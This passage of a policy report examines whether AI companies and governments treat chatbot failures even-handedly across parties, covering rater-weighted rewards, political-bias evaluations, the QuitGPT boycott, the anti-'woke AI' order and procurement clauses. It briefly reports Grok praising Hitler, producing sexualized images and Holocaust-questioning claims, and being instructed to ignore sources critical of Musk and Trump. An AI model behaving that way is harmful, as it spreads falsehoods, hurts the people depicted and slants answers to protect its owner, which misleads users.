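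A stricter rule would score each answer by whichever side likes it less. A false charge against a member of either party would then get that party's 0.6, restoring the full penalty. But either side could also veto a true answer. If a chatbot correctly reported that a court convicted a Republican governor of fraud, and 50% of Republicans but only 5% of Democrats gave the answer a thumbs-down, the rule would score the answer by the Republicans' ratings.

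| How the company combines the two sides | Penalty for the false charge | Penalty for the true report | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 0.45 | 0.275 | 0.175 |
| Whichever side is harsher | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The stricter rule lowers the false charge's score further, but it also narrows the gap between that score and the true report's. A chatbot trained this way might learn to say little about any politician's crimes. Its training would need a separate reward for accuracy, from people or programs that check the record, to make honest answers worth the risk of a low score.

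A practical obstacle is that a chatbot's answer usually has one reader, while many people rate the same note on X. The company would have to show the same answers to a panel from both sides, or train a model to predict how each side would react. A panel costs money, and the model's predictions would be least reliable for new controversies, on which the company has few ratings.

### Testing for even-handedness

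Developers also test finished models for political bias, which might reveal a tilt whatever its cause. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics with five versions of each, from an angry liberal question to an angry conservative one. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that pairs opposite requests, such as defending the Democrats' health care policy and defending the Republicans'. A model scores well if it helps both sides equally well.

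| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500 on 100 topics | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics |
| Grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| What lowers the score | Dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving opinions as its own, covering one side, refusing without good reason | Giving one side less depth, engagement or evidence |
| Results in late 2025 | GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than earlier models | Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94% |

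Anthropic also ran its test on other companies' models. Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and Grok 4 (96%) scored about the same as Claude, while GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. The small differences at the top mean little, since human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. AI graders were more consistent, but they could differ on what counts as fair. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but never did what the user asked.

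Scores have since improved. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model was slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. In October, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gave Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 a score of 99%, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a site run by AI, could not find how many prompt pairs Anthropic used or which model graded them. In its own test of Sonnet and Haiku, a grader from another company rated 34 to 36 of 36 pairs even-handed. This result is encouraging but imprecise, because even a perfect 36 is compatible with a true rate as low as 90%.

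OpenAI has published less new material. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, refers to the 2025 test but gives no new scores.

OpenAI estimated in 2025 that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic found in October 2026 that about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's share was similar, OpenAI's estimate would mean that fewer than about 0.17% of political answers, or one in 600, showed signs of bias. That rate is still low, but it is a rough estimate that combines two companies' figures from different years, and it excludes bias too subtle for OpenAI's grader to detect.

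Developers can act on such tests without relying on users' ratings. During training, Anthropic rewards Claude for matching written descriptions of its character. Under one of these, Claude's answers should not reveal whether it is conservative or liberal. This approach avoids a one-sided pool of raters but gives more power to the people who write the descriptions.

The main weakness of these tests as a check on AI failures is that they only compare the two sides with each other. A chatbot that falsely accused Democratic and Republican senators of crimes equally often could earn a perfect score. Even-handedness tests are suited to detecting the tilt that a one-sided pool of raters produces, but they miss the weakening that remains when the pool is balanced.

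Tests of political bias can also miss personalization, in which a model adapts its answers to the user. Anthropic's 2025 test used one short prompt at a time, and OpenAI's left out answers that used web search. OpenAI's angry prompts do reveal something about the user's politics, and its models' answers were less objective when those prompts were liberal than when they were conservative. That seems to conflict with Törnberg and Schimmel, who found that models moved much further for conservatives. But OpenAI measured how far answers departed from its own standard of objectivity, while Törnberg and Schimmel measured whose survey answers they resembled.

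Companies could test for selective training by asking a model the same factual questions about many politicians from both parties, using accounts whose stored conversations suggest that the user is a Democrat, a Republican or neither. They would report the number of false accusations the model made against each party's politicians, as well as the difference between the two numbers. Running the test before and after adding users' ratings to the training would show whether the ratings had made the model less careful about politicians from either party.

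## How companies and governments respond to partisan complaints

A company that learns its model falsely accuses one party's politicians more often than another's still has to decide whether to fix it. A fix takes engineers' time, which costs money, and can make the model worse at something else. Customers and governments can make ignoring the problem expensive, but customers choose companies partly for political reasons, and the officials who enforce the rules usually belong to a party.

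### Reputations that differ by party

The Axios Harris Poll 100 scores the reputations of America's most visible brands. Axios reports that OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and that the gap had grown to 12 points by May 2026. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok had also widened. Anthropic had a gap of 1 point and ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th.

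Republicans like OpenAI more than Democrats do. Research on slant would predict the opposite if a company's reputation simply followed its model's answers. In 2025, readers in both parties rated answers from OpenAI's models as left-leaning, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to suspect ChatGPT of bias against them.

Part of the gap probably reflects feelings about AI in general. In the same poll, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. John Gerzema, who runs the Harris Poll, said that all the AI firms in the ranking except Anthropic had shifted to the right. The conduct of companies and their executives may also matter. None of this shows how either party would judge OpenAI if ChatGPT defamed a senator.

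Axios also found that AI companies with narrower partisan gaps generally had better reputations. This is partly because a low score from one party pulls down a company's average. If Republicans score a company at 75 and Democrats at 63, its average is 69, but if Democrats also scored it at 75, the average would rise to 75. A company that wants to be widely liked therefore has the most to gain from the party that rates it lower.

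### What the QuitGPT boycott cost OpenAI

QuitGPT, the campaign to cancel ChatGPT over OpenAI's conduct, is the clearest case of customers acting on politics. An allied campaign, Resist and Unsubscribe, calls ChatGPT "Trump's biggest tech donor and a facilitator of ICE", the immigration enforcement agency, on its website. The donor was in fact OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million to the pro-Trump group MAGA Inc., according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026).

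The campaign gained momentum at the end of February 2026. The Trump administration had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to lift safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hours later, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

The research firm Sensor Tower measured the reaction in the United States. On Saturday, February 28, uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's downloads fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, while downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday. ChatGPT's daily downloads thus fell about 17% in two days, and Claude's roughly doubled. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store grew 775% on Saturday, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

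These percentages show that OpenAI had a very bad weekend, but not how many customers it lost, because a number that starts small can still be small after a large percentage increase. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026) misleadingly contrasts the 295% with an "average daily churn of 9 per cent", but an app that lost 9% of its users every day would lose half of them in about a week. Tech Newsday more plausibly describes 9% as the typical day-over-day rate, which is the usual change in the number of uninstalls from one day to the next.

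By June, QuitGPT said that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel. That same month, ChatGPT reached 1 billion monthly users worldwide, according to *Is ChatGPT headed the way of MSN?* (Makwana, 2026). Even if everyone who pledged had left, they would have equaled 0.07% of that total.

The boycott could have had a larger effect among paying customers. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026), a study of American card payments, found that 2.9% of consumers paid for a service from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI in April 2026. If that share held for the roughly 270 million American adults, about 7.8 million would be paying, and the 700,000 people who pledged would equal 9% of that number. This is an upper limit, since many of them may have had free accounts, lived abroad or never followed through.

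A boycott is hard to detect in a company's revenue because many customers leave anyway. In the card study, the four companies kept only 20% to 45% of their paying customers for a year, which at a steady rate would mean losing 6% to 13% every month for all reasons combined. Switching also rises when a company releases a major new model, so a fall in subscriptions after a scandal might be due to a competitor's launch.

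A ChatGPT user who is angry with OpenAI can install Claude in a minute, so the threat to leave is at least credible, unlike that of a voter who may have no other party to turn to. A 2026 report by Andrew Lisa, *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, suggests that people see chatbots as interchangeable, so price and integration with other products may decide which companies keep their users.

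QuitGPT's politics were not entirely partisan, either, since people outside the opposition party can also oppose government pressure on a company. Jennifer Huddleston, a fellow at the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute, told the Inquirer that Anthropic deserved applause for standing up to the government.

### When most of the customers are on one side

If customers leave mainly over failures that hurt their own side, a company with one-sided customers has less reason to fix failures that hurt the other side. The formula for one-sided raters also describes one-sided customers. Suppose 80% of a company's customers are Republicans, and each failure drives away 2% of the customers whose side it hurts and 0.5% of the rest:

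- A failure that hurts Republicans costs 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 1.7% of customers
- A failure that hurts Democrats costs 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 0.8% of customers

The failure that hurts Republicans loses a company about twice as many customers. But the difference is only 0.9% of customers, which a company that loses at least 6% a month might not notice. The calculation also leaves out future customers. About 97% of American consumers in the card study paid for none of the four services, so a company that wants to grow has to think about people who aren't yet customers, including those in the other party.

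The best-documented split of this kind is on X, where Republicans favor Grok for fact-checks and Democrats favor Perplexity. If only the person who asked saw each answer, errors that hurt the party that uses a chatbot less would often go unreported. Suppose 80% of Grok's questioners were Republicans and, as in the earlier model, people reported 60% of the errors that hurt their own side and 10% of those that hurt the other. They would then report 50% of the errors that hurt Republicans and 20% of those that hurt Democrats.

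Replies on X are public, so a Democrat can find and publicize an error in an answer that a Republican requested. Partisan selectivity should be a bigger problem for private chatbots whose users mostly favor one party.

Some evidence suggests xAI could have made Grok's public replies more accurate. Grok's account on X did worse than human fact-checkers, but Renault and colleagues found that the versions of Grok available to software developers did about as well as the humans. Senator Blackburn made a similar argument about Google, whose Gemini model avoided an error that its Gemma model made.

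But one-sided customers are a poor explanation for the weaker version on X, because Perplexity's account also fell short of the human standard and its questioners lean the other way. Both companies may have chosen faster or cheaper replies because they answer so many people. Only 7.6% of requests to the two accounts were for fact-checks, so accuracy on political claims may not have been a priority for either company.

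### Changes to Grok's instructions

xAI changes Grok quickly when its owner complains. In July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk called the response "idiotic" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day he released a version that answered "sub-replacement fertility rates", according to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*

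Neither answer is an AI failure, because the question asks for an opinion. Musk was changing his product to suit his views, which he is free to do. The episode still matters for accountability because it shows that xAI can respond to a complaint overnight if someone with enough influence makes it.

Users have also forced changes, including some that went against Musk's interests. In February 2025 they discovered that Grok had been instructed to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee, and the company removed the instruction. In July, xAI took Grok offline the same day it praised Hitler, and later deleted the instructions that the company blamed for the posts. Loyalty to customers on the right can't easily explain either decision. Both problems were public, embarrassing and simple to fix, so these cases may be little evidence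 of how companies respond to a false charge that one person sees in a private conversation.

The broader effect of Musk's changes is uncertain. In late 2025, Brookings gave seven chatbots two political quizzes, asking each question three times in new conversations. On the 62-question Political Compass Test, Grok had moved noticeably to the right since a 2024 study. On a 16-question Pew Research Center quiz, its answers still matched those of an "establishment liberal". The New York Times tested Grok on a set of political questions and found that its answers to more than half of them moved to the right between May and July 2025, particularly on government and the economy. It seems easier to change a model's answers to particular questions than to give it a consistent political outlook.

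Other large companies do not seem to have followed xAI. Brookings found no evidence that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Llama had become meaningfully more conservative to suit the new administration. Technology companies had found other ways to please it. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg apologized for too much censorship, and Apple's Tim Cook gave President Trump a plaque on a gold base. A public gesture costs far less than retraining a model and doesn't risk annoying users.

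Companies may hesitate to pick a side because Democrats, Republicans and independents all preferred answers with no political lean in Hall's ratings. Two conservative chatbots that Brookings tested also had problems. Arya, made by the social network Gab, gave conservative answers to nearly everything but changed its answer to the same question 42.5% of the time. Truth Search, made by Trump's Truth Social, cited a handful of conservative outlets but still scored as left-leaning, probably because it runs on Perplexity. These are small products, so their problems don't prove that a well-funded partisan chatbot would fail.

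Quizzes also measure a model's opinions, not its failures. A company could keep its model's politics steady while checking more carefully for false accusations against whichever party can do the company more harm.

### The order against "woke AI"

Governments can apply pressure that customers can't, because they are regulators and very large buyers. President Trump used the government's purchasing power in an order of July 23, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). He wrote that the government should be hesitant to regulate AI models in the private marketplace but is obliged not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas".

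Agencies may buy only large language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars them from manipulating answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

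Trump's July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", gives three examples of ideological bias in AI. One model changed the race or sex of the pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. A third answered that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Conservatives had already complained about all three. The order does not mention that Grok had praised Hitler two weeks earlier.

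The order leaves the details to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House agency that oversees federal spending. Its guidance followed on December 11, 2025, in the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

- a policy on acceptable uses of the model
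- a summary of the model, the system or its data, which often covers training, known risks and test scores
- tutorials or other guides for users
- a way for users to send feedback about answers that violate the two principles

If an agency plans a use that needs more scrutiny, such as a chatbot for the public, it may also request the developer's standing instructions to the model, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of bias tests, including tests that pair opposite political prompts. Agencies should avoid demanding a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under Trump's order the vendor then pays for removing the model.

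Federal employees can report violations to the vendor or to their agency. Vendors must offer a feedback channel, which can be as simple as an email inbox, and agencies had until March 11, 2026, to set up their own reporting process. The order gives no one the right to enforce the principles in court, not even a senator defamed by a government chatbot. It also does not cover chatbots that people use at home.

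### How agencies softened the wording

Agencies have since turned the principle of neutrality into contract terms, and its wording has become less partisan along the way.

| Document | What it requires on neutrality |
|---|---|
| Trump's order, July 2025 | No manipulation in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" |
| Budget office guidance, December 2025 | The same rule without "such as DEI" |
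| Department of Energy clause, May 2026 | No systematic favoring or disfavoring of any party, ideology or viewpoint by default |
| General Services Administration clause, October 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy and objectivity |

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) comes closest to a rule that would treat AI failures alike whichever side they hurt. Contractors must test their models for political bias, fix at their own expense any systematic bias the government finds, and check each year that the model still complies. They must let users report biased, harmful or factually wrong answers and, on request, give the government summaries of those reports. If a contractor doesn't fix a violation in time, the department can withhold payment. The rule does not yet cover the contracts under which outside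 organizations run the department's national laboratories.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, had planned stricter terms, and companies objected strongly. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) quotes a coalition of contractors, which wrote that firms that merely resell or operate someone else's model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Palantir asked the agency to withdraw the rule.

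The final version of the GSA's AI acquisitions clause dropped most mentions of the "unbiased AI principles", though the government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). This looks like a success for companies that sell to the government, whose objections were more about cost and control than party politics.

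The Pentagon has been less willing to drop the original language. In a memo of October 20, 2026, it told its buyers that compliance with the order is mandatory and gave them model contract terms, which they can adapt to the risk of each purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

### The case for the order and the case against it

The order's defenders can point out that any buyer may insist on an accurate and impartial product. A government chatbot serves people of both parties, who have equal reason to want neutral answers from it. Russell Vought, who runs the budget office, described his guidance as a way to increase trust (Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*). The order also lets vendors comply with the neutrality principle by disclosing any judgments they have built in, without having to prove that their model has no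 slant.

The conservative complaints behind the order also had some substance. Even people who disliked the right's campaign against Gemini agreed that the model's historical pictures were wrong. A partisan complaint can still lead to a rule that protects everyone. The Department of Energy's clause, for example, would apply equally to a model that favored Republicans.

Some of the order's critics accept its stated aims. Merve Hickok, whose organization campaigns for stricter AI rules, calls them "great principles to aim for" in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026). She objects that vendors can evaluate their own compliance. The guidance doesn't specify how detailed their documents must be or require independent tests, and agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". She also argues that user feedback usually goes only to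 the vendor, which has an interest in playing it down. That is a fair criticism of the vendors' channel, though agencies must also have their own reporting process.

Other critics worry that officials could abuse the rules. The term "ideological" has no agreed definition, and the order's definition of DEI includes unconscious bias and systemic racism, which many scholars regard as legitimate subjects of research. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that testing models for bias is hard to criticize, but that officials could use "ideological content" as code for views they dislike. Companies might then avoid those views even without a threat. The Center for Democracy & Technology thought GSA's shorter clause left less room for political abuse, but still some.

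The two groups of critics want different remedies. Independent tests and detailed disclosure would address Hickok's complaint, but they would also give a partisan official more material to use unless somebody outside the government set the standard. A rule limited to errors that anyone can check, such as an invented criminal charge, would be safer, but it would miss insults and unequal treatment, which require more judgment.

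### Grok as a test of the rules

The administration's treatment of Grok is the best available test of whether it applies its principles evenly. A coalition of civil society groups, including Hickok's, told the budget office that buying or using Grok violated the order. They cited Grok's statements claiming a "white genocide" in South Africa and questioning how many people died in the Holocaust. The order requires historical accuracy, and the statements about the Holocaust appear to clearly violate that requirement.

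The federal government expanded its use of Grok. In September 2025, xAI signed an 18-month contract that offers Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents per agency. The Pentagon put the model on GenAI.mil, a platform available to more than 3 million military and civilian personnel. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had told senators to expect "pretty harsh" repercussions for untruthful models, but Hickok wrote in March 2026 that the administration had not imposed them.

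The administration has some possible defenses. The contract was older than the guidance, and the guidance exempts national security systems. The government's version of Grok may also behave better than the public one, as the developers' versions did on fact-checks. Hickok concedes that the public can't see what the government versions do. These points could justify keeping Grok under review, but they are weaker reasons for using it more widely before publishing any results.

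The contrast with Anthropic makes partisan motives, or at least motives other than accuracy, look more likely. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a much harsher step than any it took against xAI. That dispute was over what the military could use Claude for, not over a false or offensive answer. The courts have divided, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A California court had found in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

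A dispute over military use of AI is a poor comparison for a chatbot's failures, and a government can have good reasons to want control over software it depends on. Still, a company watching both cases might conclude that its relations with the administration matter more than what its model says.

### When both parties act

State officials have cooperated across party lines when AI models endangered children. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general warned Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and other companies that they would be held accountable if they knowingly let their chatbots harm children. News reports had just revealed that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors. Republicans from Tennessee and South Carolina led the effort with Democrats from Illinois and North Carolina.

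In January 2026, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI about Grok's sexualized images. Republicans must have been among them, because Democrats hold only about two dozen of these offices in the states and Washington, D.C., and adding all five territories would still leave fewer than 35.

The second letter shows that Republicans in the states were willing to criticize Musk's company, while in Congress the best-known complaint about the same images came from three Democrats. This suggests that approval alone doesn't explain why Republicans in Washington were silent. State attorneys general don't answer to the president and don't have to defend the Pentagon's contracts.

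However, the victims of these failures weren't associated with a political party. The letters are consistent with YouGov's finding that more than nine in ten members of each party want to ban AI tools from making sexual images of children. They don't show how the same officials would respond to a chatbot that defamed a Democratic senator. When Missouri's attorney general thought that chatbots had treated Trump unfairly, he wrote to the companies on his own. Signing a letter also takes little effort for officials of either party.

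State laws are stronger evidence of commitment, but votes on them are a poor test of bipartisanship. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Some Republicans voted for New York's bill, but Democrats controlled both legislatures and could have passed either law without Republican votes. The laws also mainly address catastrophic risks, such as AI helping people make weapons, and would not cover a false bribery charge.

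In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although allies of President Trump had supported the ban. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but he excluded child safety protections from the laws he wanted Congress to override. Both parties seem willing to defend AI regulation that protects children, even when they disagree about the rest.

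### Trust in regulators and the party in power

Public support for enforcement may depend on who enforces the rules. In 2024, under President Biden, and again in February 2026, under President Trump, Pew Research Center asked Americans how confident they were that the government would regulate AI effectively and that companies would develop and use it responsibly. The table, from Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), shows the percentage with little or no confidence. Each party's figures include people who lean toward it.

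| | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government to regulate AI | 70 | 61 | 54 | 74 |
| Companies to use AI responsibly | 60 | 53 | 59 | 65 |

Republicans were 16 points more doubtful than Democrats about the government in 2024 and 13 points less doubtful in 2026. Democrats' doubts rose by 20 points over that period, while Republicans' fell by 9. Because these changes were unequal, either opinion depended on more than which party held the White House, or that factor affected the two parties differently.

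One way to read this is to split each change into a part that both parties share (*c*) and a part that depends on whether one's own party governs (*p*):

- Democrats: *c* + *p* = 20
- Republicans: *c* − *p* = −9

The solution, *c* = 5.5 and *p* = 14.5, suggests that Americans in general became somewhat more doubtful and that the change of president moved each party about 14.5 points, in opposite directions. The same calculation for companies gives *p* = 6.5 and almost no shared change, so partisans seem to have changed their minds about the regulator more than twice as much as about the companies it regulates.

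The split assumes that a change of president affects both parties equally, which two surveys can't test. It also doesn't prove that anyone is being unreasonable. A Democrat who wants strict regulation has good reason to expect less of the Trump administration, which has promoted AI and opposed many state rules. A Republican who thinks the Biden administration pressured technology companies to censor conservatives also has good reason to trust the government more now. Pollsters could separate party loyalty from policy by describing the same enforcement action to everyone and changing only which administration took it.

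Distrust of regulators could weaken accountability whichever party is in power. Jungherr and colleagues found that support for stopping AI development rose more when people read about deception by the other party, so a scandal may raise demand for action among the people who trust the current regulator least. If three quarters of Democrats doubt that the government can regulate AI effectively, they may dismiss even a well-founded penalty as political, and Republicans could do the same under a Democratic president. A company facing a penalty could then easily defend itself to half the public by calling the penalty political.

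### Severity or grievance

Under Trump, the federal government has not reserved its toughest responses for the worst AI failures. The president issued his order in response to complaints from his own side, including complaints about inaccurate pictures of Vikings. Grok praised Hitler and made sexualized images of women without their consent, yet it gained federal users. The government imposed its toughest sanction on a company that had refused the military's terms. State officials of both parties, by contrast, acted on harm to children, which most people would rank among the worst AI failures.

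This suggests that the federal government chooses which complaints to take up largely based on the governing party's grievances, and that severity matters more when a failure has no partisan target. The first claim is less certain because it relies on a few prominent decisions by one administration, and price, military needs and personal relations with Musk could explain some of them equally well. The rules that agencies have written are more even-handed than the politics that produced them.

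As of December 2026, there appears to be no public case of an agency ending a contract because a model violated the two principles. Agencies also don't seem to have published how many violations their employees reported, which party or group the answers hurt, or how vendors responded. With that data, researchers could take failures of similar severity and compare how often reports led to a correction when the answer hurt Democrats and when it hurt Republicans.

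Comparing administrations would be even better, but it may never be possible under the same rules. Unless the budget office extends its guidance, the guidance will expire on December 11, 2027, more than a year before the next president takes office.
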